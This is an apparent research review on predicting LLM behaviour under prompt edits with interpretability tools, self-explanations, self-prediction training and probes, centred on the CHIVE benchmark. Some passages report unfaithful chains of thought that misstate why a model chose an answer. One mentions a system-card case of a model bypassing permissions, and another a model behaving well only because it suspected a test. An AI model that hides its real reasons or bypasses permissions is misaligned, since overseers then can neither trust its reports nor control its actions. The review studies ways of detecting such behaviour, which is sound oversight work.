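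With the names `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The agent concluded that the names `max` and `min` together led Gemma to predict a range between the two, regardless of the arithmetic result.

In the last step, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations that average at least 8 out of 10 go forward. A full investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

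Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For example, the report on `randomNum` rejects the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to seem helpful. But asking Gemma to point out bugs halved the error rate, so the idea may be partly right.

The pipeline found many kinds of behaviour. In one case, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. In another, a model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted".

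### Turning experiments into test questions

Each investigation yields up to four claims. Each claim consists of a behaviour, its rate on the original prompt, and a specific edit predicted to change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between.

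The gap protects the labels from sampling noise. With 30 responses to each version of a prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 points. A shift of 50 points is nearly four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

Each false claim tests a cause that the investigating agent had thought plausible, such as the surrounding script in the `randomNum` case. A separate model describes each edit without seeing its effect, so the wording can't reveal the answer.

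Three filters then remove unsuitable claims. The first keeps only behaviours with a concrete cause, so it would exclude a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial changes to the prompt. The second repeats each edit from its description and drops the claim if the result doesn't recur. The third drops claims whose edits changed several things at once. For Gemma, the first filter, which also balanced true and false claims, reduced 4,433 claims to 1,637, and the other two reduced them to 1,294. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, 4,041 claims fell to 1,497.

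### The predictor and its tools

The predictor in the main test is Claude Opus 4.8. It receives the prompt, the model's response and one claim, and outputs a probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor receives no other input.

The other predictors can also make up to five calls to one tool before they answer. With the activation oracle, the predictor picks a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about the activations there. With the NLA, it picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description of the activation at each. With the SAE, it picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets the 15 strongest features at each, with their descriptions. No predictor can question the model or run it on another prompt, so a better score with a tool would have to come from the activations, not from extra prompting.

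### No tool improved the predictions

The table shows how well three different predictors separated true from false Gemma claims, measured by AUROC.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

All nine scores with a tool are below the corresponding baseline. For Opus, the 95% interval for each tool's difference from the baseline includes zero. (A separate table in the paper gives the NLA's difference as −0.012 instead of the −0.006 that these figures imply, but neither is distinguishable from zero.)

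By a standard approximation, each Opus score has a 95% interval of about ±0.023, and the difference between two of them has a margin of at most about ±0.033. The test can therefore rule out a gain much larger than 0.03, but it would probably miss a gain of 0.01.

Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE, so tool output can make predictions worse. On Qwen3-8B, Opus had an AUROC of about 0.81 from the transcript alone, and again no tool improved on it.

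The tools did change many of Opus's answers. The next table shows how often each tool reversed them, after converting Opus's probabilities to yes or no. The last two columns are rough counts calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Tool | Answers reversed on true claims | Answers reversed on false claims | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 11% | 9% | about 60 | about 70 |
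| NLA | 16% | 10% | about 70 | about 100 |
| SAE | 13% | 8% | about 55 | about 80 |

Most of the reversals were from predicting a change to predicting no change. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims but rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its overall accuracy fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. AUROC changed less because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims, and a general shift towards "no effect" leaves much of that ranking intact.

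#### Attempts to make the tools work

The researchers varied the number of calls from two to ten and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64, in case a poor setup had caused the null result. The difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. For transcripts under 800 tokens, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, to remove the risk of choosing the wrong ones, but this didn't help either.

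They rewrote the predictor's instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings for each tool. They also trained new activation oracles for Qwen3-8B on additional data. None of this produced an improvement.

The tools also gave no uplift on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims, where all the predictors scored a few points lower. The full set matters because the filters could have hidden a benefit by removing the hardest claims, where the transcript is least informative.

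### When the model's reasoning is visible but misleading

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, which added a chain of thought of up to 1,024 tokens to the transcript. The transcript-only AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.87, probably because the reasoning helps the predictor. The two runs produced different behaviours and claims, so this comparison is rough. No tool improved on the 0.87 baseline.

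The tools also added nothing on the 933 claims for which the transcript-only predictor gave a probability between 25% and 75%. The predictor's AUROC on these claims was 0.78, which left room to improve, so a strong baseline doesn't fully explain the result.

Some of the chains of thought were unfaithful. One prompt asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who believed the stated reason would have expected the move to make no difference.

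In another case, a user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson is "the world's first fascist dictator", but the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of them, the reasoning didn't discuss how to portray Wilson. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 of 30 responses, so the model's knowledge of the real person seems to have overridden the request.

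An internal tool could be most useful in cases like these, but Karvonen and colleagues offer them as examples and don't score the tools separately on unfaithful reasoning. The null result is an average over all the claims, many of which probably involve reasoning that is accurate enough to help. A tool could help with a few misleading chains of thought without noticeably changing that average.

### Why the outputs did not help

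Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. Both nearly always appeared in the tool outputs, but almost never with a statement that one caused the other. A language model checked the NLA descriptions that the predictor had requested for 479 true Gemma claims, and found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%, so the statements were not missing simply because the predictor had requested the wrong descriptions.

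Weaker hints were more common. A second check, done without knowing whether each claim was true, found some support for the causal link in the descriptions for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved it by only 0.001, so they provided almost no useful information beyond what the predictor already got from the transcript.

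These checks depend on a language model's judgement, and Karvonen and colleagues present them as a preliminary diagnosis. They also cover only the NLA. In CHIVE, the predictor could ask an activation oracle directly about a cause, but it still did no better.

#### One success and two failures

Opus sometimes used the NLA well. One prompt asked for the best small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit required the chatbot to reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, Opus estimated a 50% chance that the edit would change Gemma's answer. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention whether models could generate text. Opus inferred that Gemma wasn't considering this, so the edit was less likely to matter, and lowered its estimate to 25%. The lower estimate was better, since Gemma kept recommending models like MiniLM after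 the edit.

The same inference failed in another case. Gemma had to write an introduction to a tabloid story about a *Gilligan's Island* star who gave the crew "more than expected", and it invented a tale of secret charity. The proposed edit changed "crew" to "fans". The NLA's description of the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so Opus lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would remove the charity story from 34% to 20%, but the edit did remove it. An NLA leaves out most of what is happening in a model, so a missing concept is weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter. If Opus often reasoned this way, that would help explain why the tools made it more likely to predict "no effect".

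An NLA can also suggest a wrong cause. In a task about the streaming site Twitch, the user asked what goals streamers set but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. Changing that default stopped it from doing so. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions pointed to famous streamers. Without the NLA, Opus had found that the name appeared only in that default setting, and it put the chance that changing the default would stop the lookup at 56%. With the NLA, it lowered that estimate to 32%. All three examples come from earlier runs and don't count towards the main results.

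#### Informative about the text, but the predictor has the text

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's published NLA for Gemma-3-27B and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76.3% of the claims in the NLA's descriptions. A language model that saw only those descriptions still picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 98.2% of the time.

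Both results fit with what happened in CHIVE. The descriptions contain a lot of information about what the model has read, mixed with invented details. CHIVE's predictor already has the text, so most of the accurate information is redundant, while the invented details are new to it. (Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model, for instance if it had inferred something that the text doesn't say.)

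Lek and colleagues also developed a training method that lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims on the smaller Gemma-3-12B from 77.8% to 60.8%. More accurate descriptions might mislead a predictor less often, but they wouldn't necessarily include the cause of a behaviour.

Activation tools can beat transcript readers at predicting what a model is already preparing to do. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, an activation oracle predicted features of a response that the model had not yet written, such as its topic and opening words. It was right 71% of the time, while a much larger model that read only the prompt was right 48% of the time. The oracle had an advantage because its training included predicting responses. The tasks also differ in what the activations could contain, because a model about to write a response may well represent how it will begin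 but has no obvious reason to represent what it would have written if the prompt had been different.

### What the test leaves out

The test allows tools to read activations but not to change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering, in which researchers push a model's activations in a chosen direction, because changing the model's internal state is close to running the edit itself. The predictor would then be measuring the answer instead of predicting it.

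In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) show what these methods can reveal. They had two small open models judge whether the writers of online posts were in the wrong, with and without a remark from the user saying that the writer was in the wrong. The remark lowered the accuracy of one model, a version of DeepSeek R1, from 72.3% to 62.5%. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that only 113 of 500 sampled responses explicitly mentioned the remark.

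To find where the remark had its effect, Im and colleagues kept each response fixed and compared the model's probabilities for every next token with and without the remark. They then copied activations from one run into the other at the final question and at punctuation and line breaks. This closed 19.3% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities for the DeepSeek model, and a similar procedure closed 16.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. Copying the same number of activations at random positions had a much smaller effect, so part of the remark's influence passed through tokens that seem to carry little meaning. The method can't predict an edit's effect, because it needs activations from both versions of the prompt, but it can help explain the effect afterwards.

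CHIVE also leaves out circuit tracing and methods that examine a model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, in which case these methods might be necessary. Alternatively, activations may contain the information but current tools fail to extract it, or predictors may need better ways to use those tools. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

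CHIVE also doesn't test gradient attribution or RelP, the only internal methods that helped in Pando. They might do better than the three tools it does test, because they estimate which parts of the input affect the output. But they would be harder to apply here than in Pando, where the output was a yes or a no. A behaviour such as inventing a charity story is spread over hundreds of tokens, so a researcher would have to choose what to measure the gradient of.

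Nobody knows the best score a predictor could achieve without running the edits. Some effects may be impossible to foresee, so a baseline of 0.81 may be closer to the limit than it looks. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict the effects of these edits did about as well as Opus reading the transcript, which is consistent with a low limit but doesn't establish one.

The behaviours are also a selected group. Each has a cause that a simple edit can isolate, and a claim counts as true only if the behaviour shifts by at least 50 points, which excludes many rarer behaviours. Most are mistakes or odd choices by fairly small models. The method may find fewer such cases in stronger models, since the same prompts yielded only 1,076 usable claims for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the study.

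Another possibility, raised by a reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, is that some of the behaviours may be simple associations from the training data. For example, if lists of television shows usually begin with the best one, a model might favour the first show without any intermediate step that a tool could detect.

### The argument for a checkable proxy

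Predicting the effect of these edits has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that it is largely unavoidable. Internal tools are most useful when nothing else can check their answers, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Nobody can measure the tools' accuracy in those cases, so the alternative is to test them on similar questions with known answers. Success on those questions would be a reason to trust the tools more where their answers can't be checked, and failure would be a bad sign.

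How much the result counts against the tools depends on how closely the test resembles their real uses. In a commentary in the forum version, a co-author calls the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools, but says other tests would have given them a better chance of succeeding. Every behaviour in CHIVE depends on something in the prompt that an experimenter can edit. It is much harder to create a realistic test that gives a model the chance to kill someone, and then vary how realistic it looks. It is also hard to study a model's dishonesty from its answers alone when the flaws in those answers are too subtle for people to notice.

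Developers also use the tools to describe what a model believed. Anthropic often does this in system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, for example when it wrote that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". CHIVE doesn't test whether a tool can detect such a belief. But Karvonen and colleagues point out, in a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that belief. That is a prediction about a changed situation, and the tools did not improve such predictions in CHIVE.

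They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence, and that researchers should confirm them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also note that most of the case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tool added.

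## Asking the model: whether self-explanations help predict its behaviour

CHIVE's predictors could read a model's activations but couldn't ask it questions. Asking is easy, and it works even when outsiders can't access a model's internals. The reply is a stated rationale, so it may be unfaithful. Whether it still helps an observer predict the model's behaviour depends heavily on how researchers choose the test questions and on what the observer could predict without it.

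### The original test

Chen and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks: answering yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and choosing the better of two replies to a post. For each explanation, language models wrote six to ten related questions. Annotators judged whether the explanation implied how the model would answer each one, using ordinary knowledge where necessary. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies no answer to that question. On the yes-or-no task, the explanations implied an answer to about 59% of the questions.

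Precision on that task averaged about 80%. For GPT-4, it was 81.1% when the model reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. On the other task, it was 93.0% with reasoning before the answer and 91.5% with an explanation afterwards. Reasoning before the answer gave the reader no clear advantage, although it might seem more likely to reveal what drove the answer.

These figures don't measure how much the explanations improved prediction, because there is no baseline without them. The test questions also depended on the explanation, so a narrow explanation might be tested only on narrow questions. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of the questions separately and found no correlation with precision.

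### A baseline without the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. They took cases from public datasets and described them in words, such as a male patient in his forties with normal blood pressure and a certain type of chest pain. A model predicted whether he had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the case and the answer, and guessed what the first model would say about another patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The other patient came from the same dataset and differed from the first in at most two features.

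The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects ranging from diabetes to moral dilemmas, and five models acted as predictors. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

A predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, so the researchers also divided the uplift by the room that was left:

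$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction mistakes that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the mistakes, so the NSG is 33%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average score across models was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset but 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations made no measurable difference or made predictions worse.

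Some of the remaining mistakes are unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated its effect by sampling many answers from two models and scoring an ideal predictor that always chose each model's most likely answer. The ideal predictor reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the real predictors reached 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

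When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, between 88% and 95% of the gain remained, so most of it did not come from anything only the original model could know. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, the largest drop of the five families, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. One plausible reason is that models judge such cases in similar ways, so a sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease helps to predict any of them.

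### Useful on average, misleading in particular cases

Uplift is a net figure:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{share of predictions corrected} - \text{share of predictions spoiled}$$

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without seeing the model's explanations. With them, it corrects 17 of its mistakes but changes 7 correct predictions to wrong ones, so it gets 80 right. The uplift is 10 points, but the predictor can't tell which 7 cases the explanations led it to get wrong.

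In one scenario, a car was about to hit four men and could swerve into four women instead. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle implied going straight again, but the model swerved. The men died in both versions, which suggests that the model's choices depended on gender rather than on the stated principle.

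Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. These rates may include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, so they don't measure how often explanations caused the errors.

When a model predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes to race or sex made little difference. The misleading explanations therefore did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts. They leave open whether explanations would still be useful if a model had an incentive to hide its reasons.

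The average benefit of self-explanations in ordinary cases may be a poor guide for an auditor who looks only at suspicious ones. In Pando, prefilled explanations helped only when they were faithful.

### Models that misplace their own decision boundaries

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, gives a more pessimistic picture. The researchers asked models to explain a decision by changing the input until they would have decided differently. For example, a doctor might ask what would have to change for a model to rate a patient as low risk, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. The researchers could check the answer by giving the model the changed case in a new conversation.

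The researchers used three small artificial datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each contained every combination of values for two to four features, or 1,600 to 1,936 cases. They ran a model on every case to find the smallest change that would reverse its answer, then compared that change with the one the model suggested. The study therefore needed no predictor and had no baseline for measuring uplift.

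When the seven models could suggest any change, the change nearly always worked but was far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. A user learns almost nothing from such a change about where the model switches from one answer to the other.

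When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models usually changed too little. On the income dataset, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%, so a user who relied on them to predict the models' answers would have been wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Across all the datasets, the models found the smallest such change in only 14.9% of cases.

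The failures didn't come from unstable decisions. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed every time. Bad arithmetic can't be the only cause either, since o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 separate tests of comparing distances. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer and wrote as if another model were making the decision. Instructing it to predict itself step by step raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

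These results are compatible with the positive ones. An explanation that mentions blood pressure can help an observer predict many decisions even if the model cannot identify which reading would change its decision. The 2026 study also grouped numbers into broad ranges such as "between 40 and 50 years old", so its predictors seldom needed an exact threshold.

### Harder test questions

The benefit disappeared when Karvonen and colleagues used edits to real prompts as the test questions. They asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own odd behaviour, then gave the explanations and the full transcript to five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions over the transcript alone, even for the weakest predictor.

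Karvonen and colleagues think the type of task may explain the difference from the positive study. A patient record is a short list of facts, and a model can explain its answer by naming the ones that usually matter. CHIVE selects surprising behaviour, such as a coding mistake that depends on the names of two parameters, so the usual reasons are likely to be wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention another 2026 study, by Hong and Roth, which also found that explanations helped. It used questions that a language model had written in a single domain.

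| Study | Test questions | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions written to fit each explanation | An explanation of the answer the model had rejected |
| Mayne, Kang and colleagues | Real cases that differ in at most two features | The same predictor without the explanation |
| Mayne, Kearns and colleagues | Every combination of two to four features | The smallest change that really reverses the answer |
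| Karvonen and colleagues | Edits to real prompts | The same predictor with only the transcript |

### Training the chain of thought to mention what mattered

Training might improve how well models explain themselves. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let a predictor work out their answers to changed versions of the questions.

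In the main version, the researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question and ran the model with and without it. A predictor read the hinted question, the chain of thought and the answer, then guessed what the model would say without the hint. If the guess was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to say that the hint had influenced it, with up to ten attempts to get the predictor to guess correctly. Training pushed the model towards the successful versions and away from the failures, but did not discourage it from following hints.

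One question was whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last donut when a husband had said he was saving it. The user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no because eating the donut was a minor matter, without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it again answered no, but explained that eating the donut would typically count as unacceptable and that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". From this explanation, a reader could tell that the model would have answered yes without the user's remark.

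Hase and Potts scored the hint experiments by the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor identifies, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. The main reported gain was 35 points. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, TPR rose from 12% to 87% while FPR stayed below 3%, so the model had not learned to attribute every answer to a hint.

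On general questions, which a language model wrote by changing the topic or reversing the wording, the gain was only 2 points. This is a gain in ordinary accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35, but the difference in scale doesn't explain the contrast. If a hint had driven 35% of the answers, the rise in TPR from 12% to 87% would have added about 26 points of accuracy ($0.35 \times 75$).

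Some of the small gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better explanations. The baseline predictor was given the model's answer but not its chain of thought. On two of the four datasets, the advantage of adding the chain of thought grew, from 1.5 points to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3. On the other two, the more consistent answers improved the baseline as well.

The training also had little effect on hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% with these hints, compared with 34% to 72% with hints in favour of an option. Hase and Potts trained separate models for hints and for general questions, and saw no transfer between the two. Such training seems to teach a model to report certain kinds of influence, so an observer can't assume it will report others.

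### Training models to predict themselves

Another approach trains a model to predict its own behaviour directly, without asking for an explanation. In the hint version, the model receives a question with a hint and predicts whether its answer would change if the hint were removed.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much broader set of edits. They used CHIVE to produce 36,824 claims about Qwen3-8B and 40,368 about Qwen3.5-397B. They turned each claim into a follow-up question to one of the model's own responses, asking whether a certain edit would change the behaviour, and trained the model to answer yes or no.

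Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims based on transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour. They also improved on hints, which the training had not included. The table gives approximate accuracy on two hint tests, calculated from the published error rates. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
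|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints in exam questions | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints in exam questions | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would change, while the larger model almost never predicted this on the opinion test. After training, the larger model still predicted a change too rarely, so its accuracy understates how well it ranked the cases.

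Opus had no training on these claims and no special knowledge of the Qwen models, but the trained models only matched it to within 0.03 AUROC on new CHIVE claims. They were ahead by 0.015 and 0.033 on the unfiltered claims, mostly on behaviours with vague causes. An observer with a strong outside model therefore gains little from this training. The training might matter more for the most capable models, since no stronger outside model would be available to read their transcripts.

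Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong predictors could already do well from the transcript, so relying on those claims was more likely to reduce their accuracy.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider can learn?

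A model that predicts itself well may have learned from examples how it tends to behave. It may also have privileged access, which means it can use information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks.

To separate these explanations, researchers train two models on identical data about one target: the target itself (self-trained) and a different model (cross-trained). Both can learn any pattern in the examples, so if the target has privileged access, the self-trained model should do better. Researchers should also repeat the test with the roles reversed, in case one model is just a better learner.

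*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a clear advantage in training a model to explain its own behaviour. The models predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without a hint, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B was completely right 83.4% of the time after training, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9% for Qwen without training. On predicting what would happen if some of Qwen's activations were replaced, the trained Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%.

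In a third task, models had to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 on them. The larger model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. Much of the smaller model's advantage on this task may therefore come from the activations already being in its format.

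Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on CHIVE claims with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about either itself or the other model. For claims about either model, the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

Other results are also mixed. According to Hase and Potts, a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own output better than another model could. Karvonen and colleagues report that the same study found no such advantage with hints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models were no better at identifying their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) than that of other models.

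Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned general patterns in its behaviour, which would take more data when the claims are varied. The tasks also differ in how easily a model can work out the answer by doing the task itself. Removing a hint leaves an ordinary exam question, so Qwen can find its new answer by solving it, while Llama would have to learn which answers Qwen tends to give. A CHIVE claim concerns how often a behaviour would appear across many long responses, and the model has to answer in one word, so it cannot try the task first.

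Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Introspective Coupling* that models draw on their own answers in this way. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing a hint would change its answer, and penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the training labels no longer described it correctly. In those cases, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions, although it had been trained only on labels for the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

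When activations were copied from one exam question into another, changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation (correlation 0.89). In another experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions without being trained to explain them. In 90.5% of cases, it could then correctly predict how removing a hint would change its answer.

This could help developers, because the explanations might stay accurate as further training changes the model, without new labels. Guo and colleagues also replaced all of Qwen's labels with Llama's, although the two sets agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still described its own behaviour better than they described Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

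But each model was trained on only one narrow task in which a single, known part of the prompt might matter. Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty when training Qwen3-8B on the more varied CHIVE claims. The model's ordinary behaviour barely changed, but its predictions did not improve.

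## Trained probes and text classifiers on reasoning that hides or misstates the decision

Researchers can train a small classifier on labelled examples of a model's behaviour, leaving the model itself unchanged, instead of training the model to predict itself. The classifier can be a probe, which uses the model's activations, or a text classifier, which uses only the words of the chain of thought. A text classifier needs no access to the model's internals, so comparing the two shows whether the activations improve prediction. Pando barely tested trained classifiers and CHIVE left them out, so the evidence comes from other studies.

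### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks, each with two possible answers. The models had to judge whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether someone's behaviour is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

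Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activation at that final colon. The researchers averaged the activations that came before "yes" answers, did the same for "no" answers, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction $w$. The probe gives a new activation a high score if it points in a similar direction to $w$.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the probe's AUROC on 500 new questions. The second is the share of questions that the model answered correctly after reasoning. That share is a rough baseline, because always predicting the correct answer would match the model's answer about that often.

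| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 / 0.77 | 0.996 / 0.81 | 0.924 / 0.76 | 0.688 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 / 0.88 | 0.996 / 0.89 | 0.956 / 0.89 | 0.878 / 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 / 0.67 | 0.993 / 0.85 | 0.808 / 0.74 | 0.707 / 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 / 0.79 | 0.998 / 0.87 | 0.903 / 0.81 | 0.690 / 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 / 0.87 | 0.998 / 0.86 | 0.961 / 0.87 | 0.778 / 0.89 |

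On the first three tasks, the probes did better than this baseline for every model, so they must have predicted many of the models' mistakes as well as their correct answers. On logical deduction, always predicting the correct answer would have worked better than the probe for three of the five models. Writing out the reasoning also helped the models most on this task, which suggests that they often worked out the answer as they wrote.

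A probe can accurately predict a model's answer early even when different reasoning would change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots, the models seldom changed their answers. But when the researchers substituted flawed reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, a task with some of the best probe results. The probe could predict the answer that the model's own reasoning would reach, but that prediction would have been wrong for most of the edited chains.

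#### What steering added

A probe can use information that has no effect on the answer. To test whether their direction mattered, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's activation $x$ at every token the model wrote:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They tried this on questions the model had answered correctly, always pushing towards the wrong answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to $w$.

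Pushing the model along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing it along a random direction in every case. At high strengths, random pushes still changed about half of the answers, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing. The gap was widest for the two largest models, because random pushes affected them less.

Steering also changed the reasoning. On one sports question, it led the model to write falsely that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A reader could catch either error by checking the facts and the logic, but would not learn from the text that steering had determined the answer.

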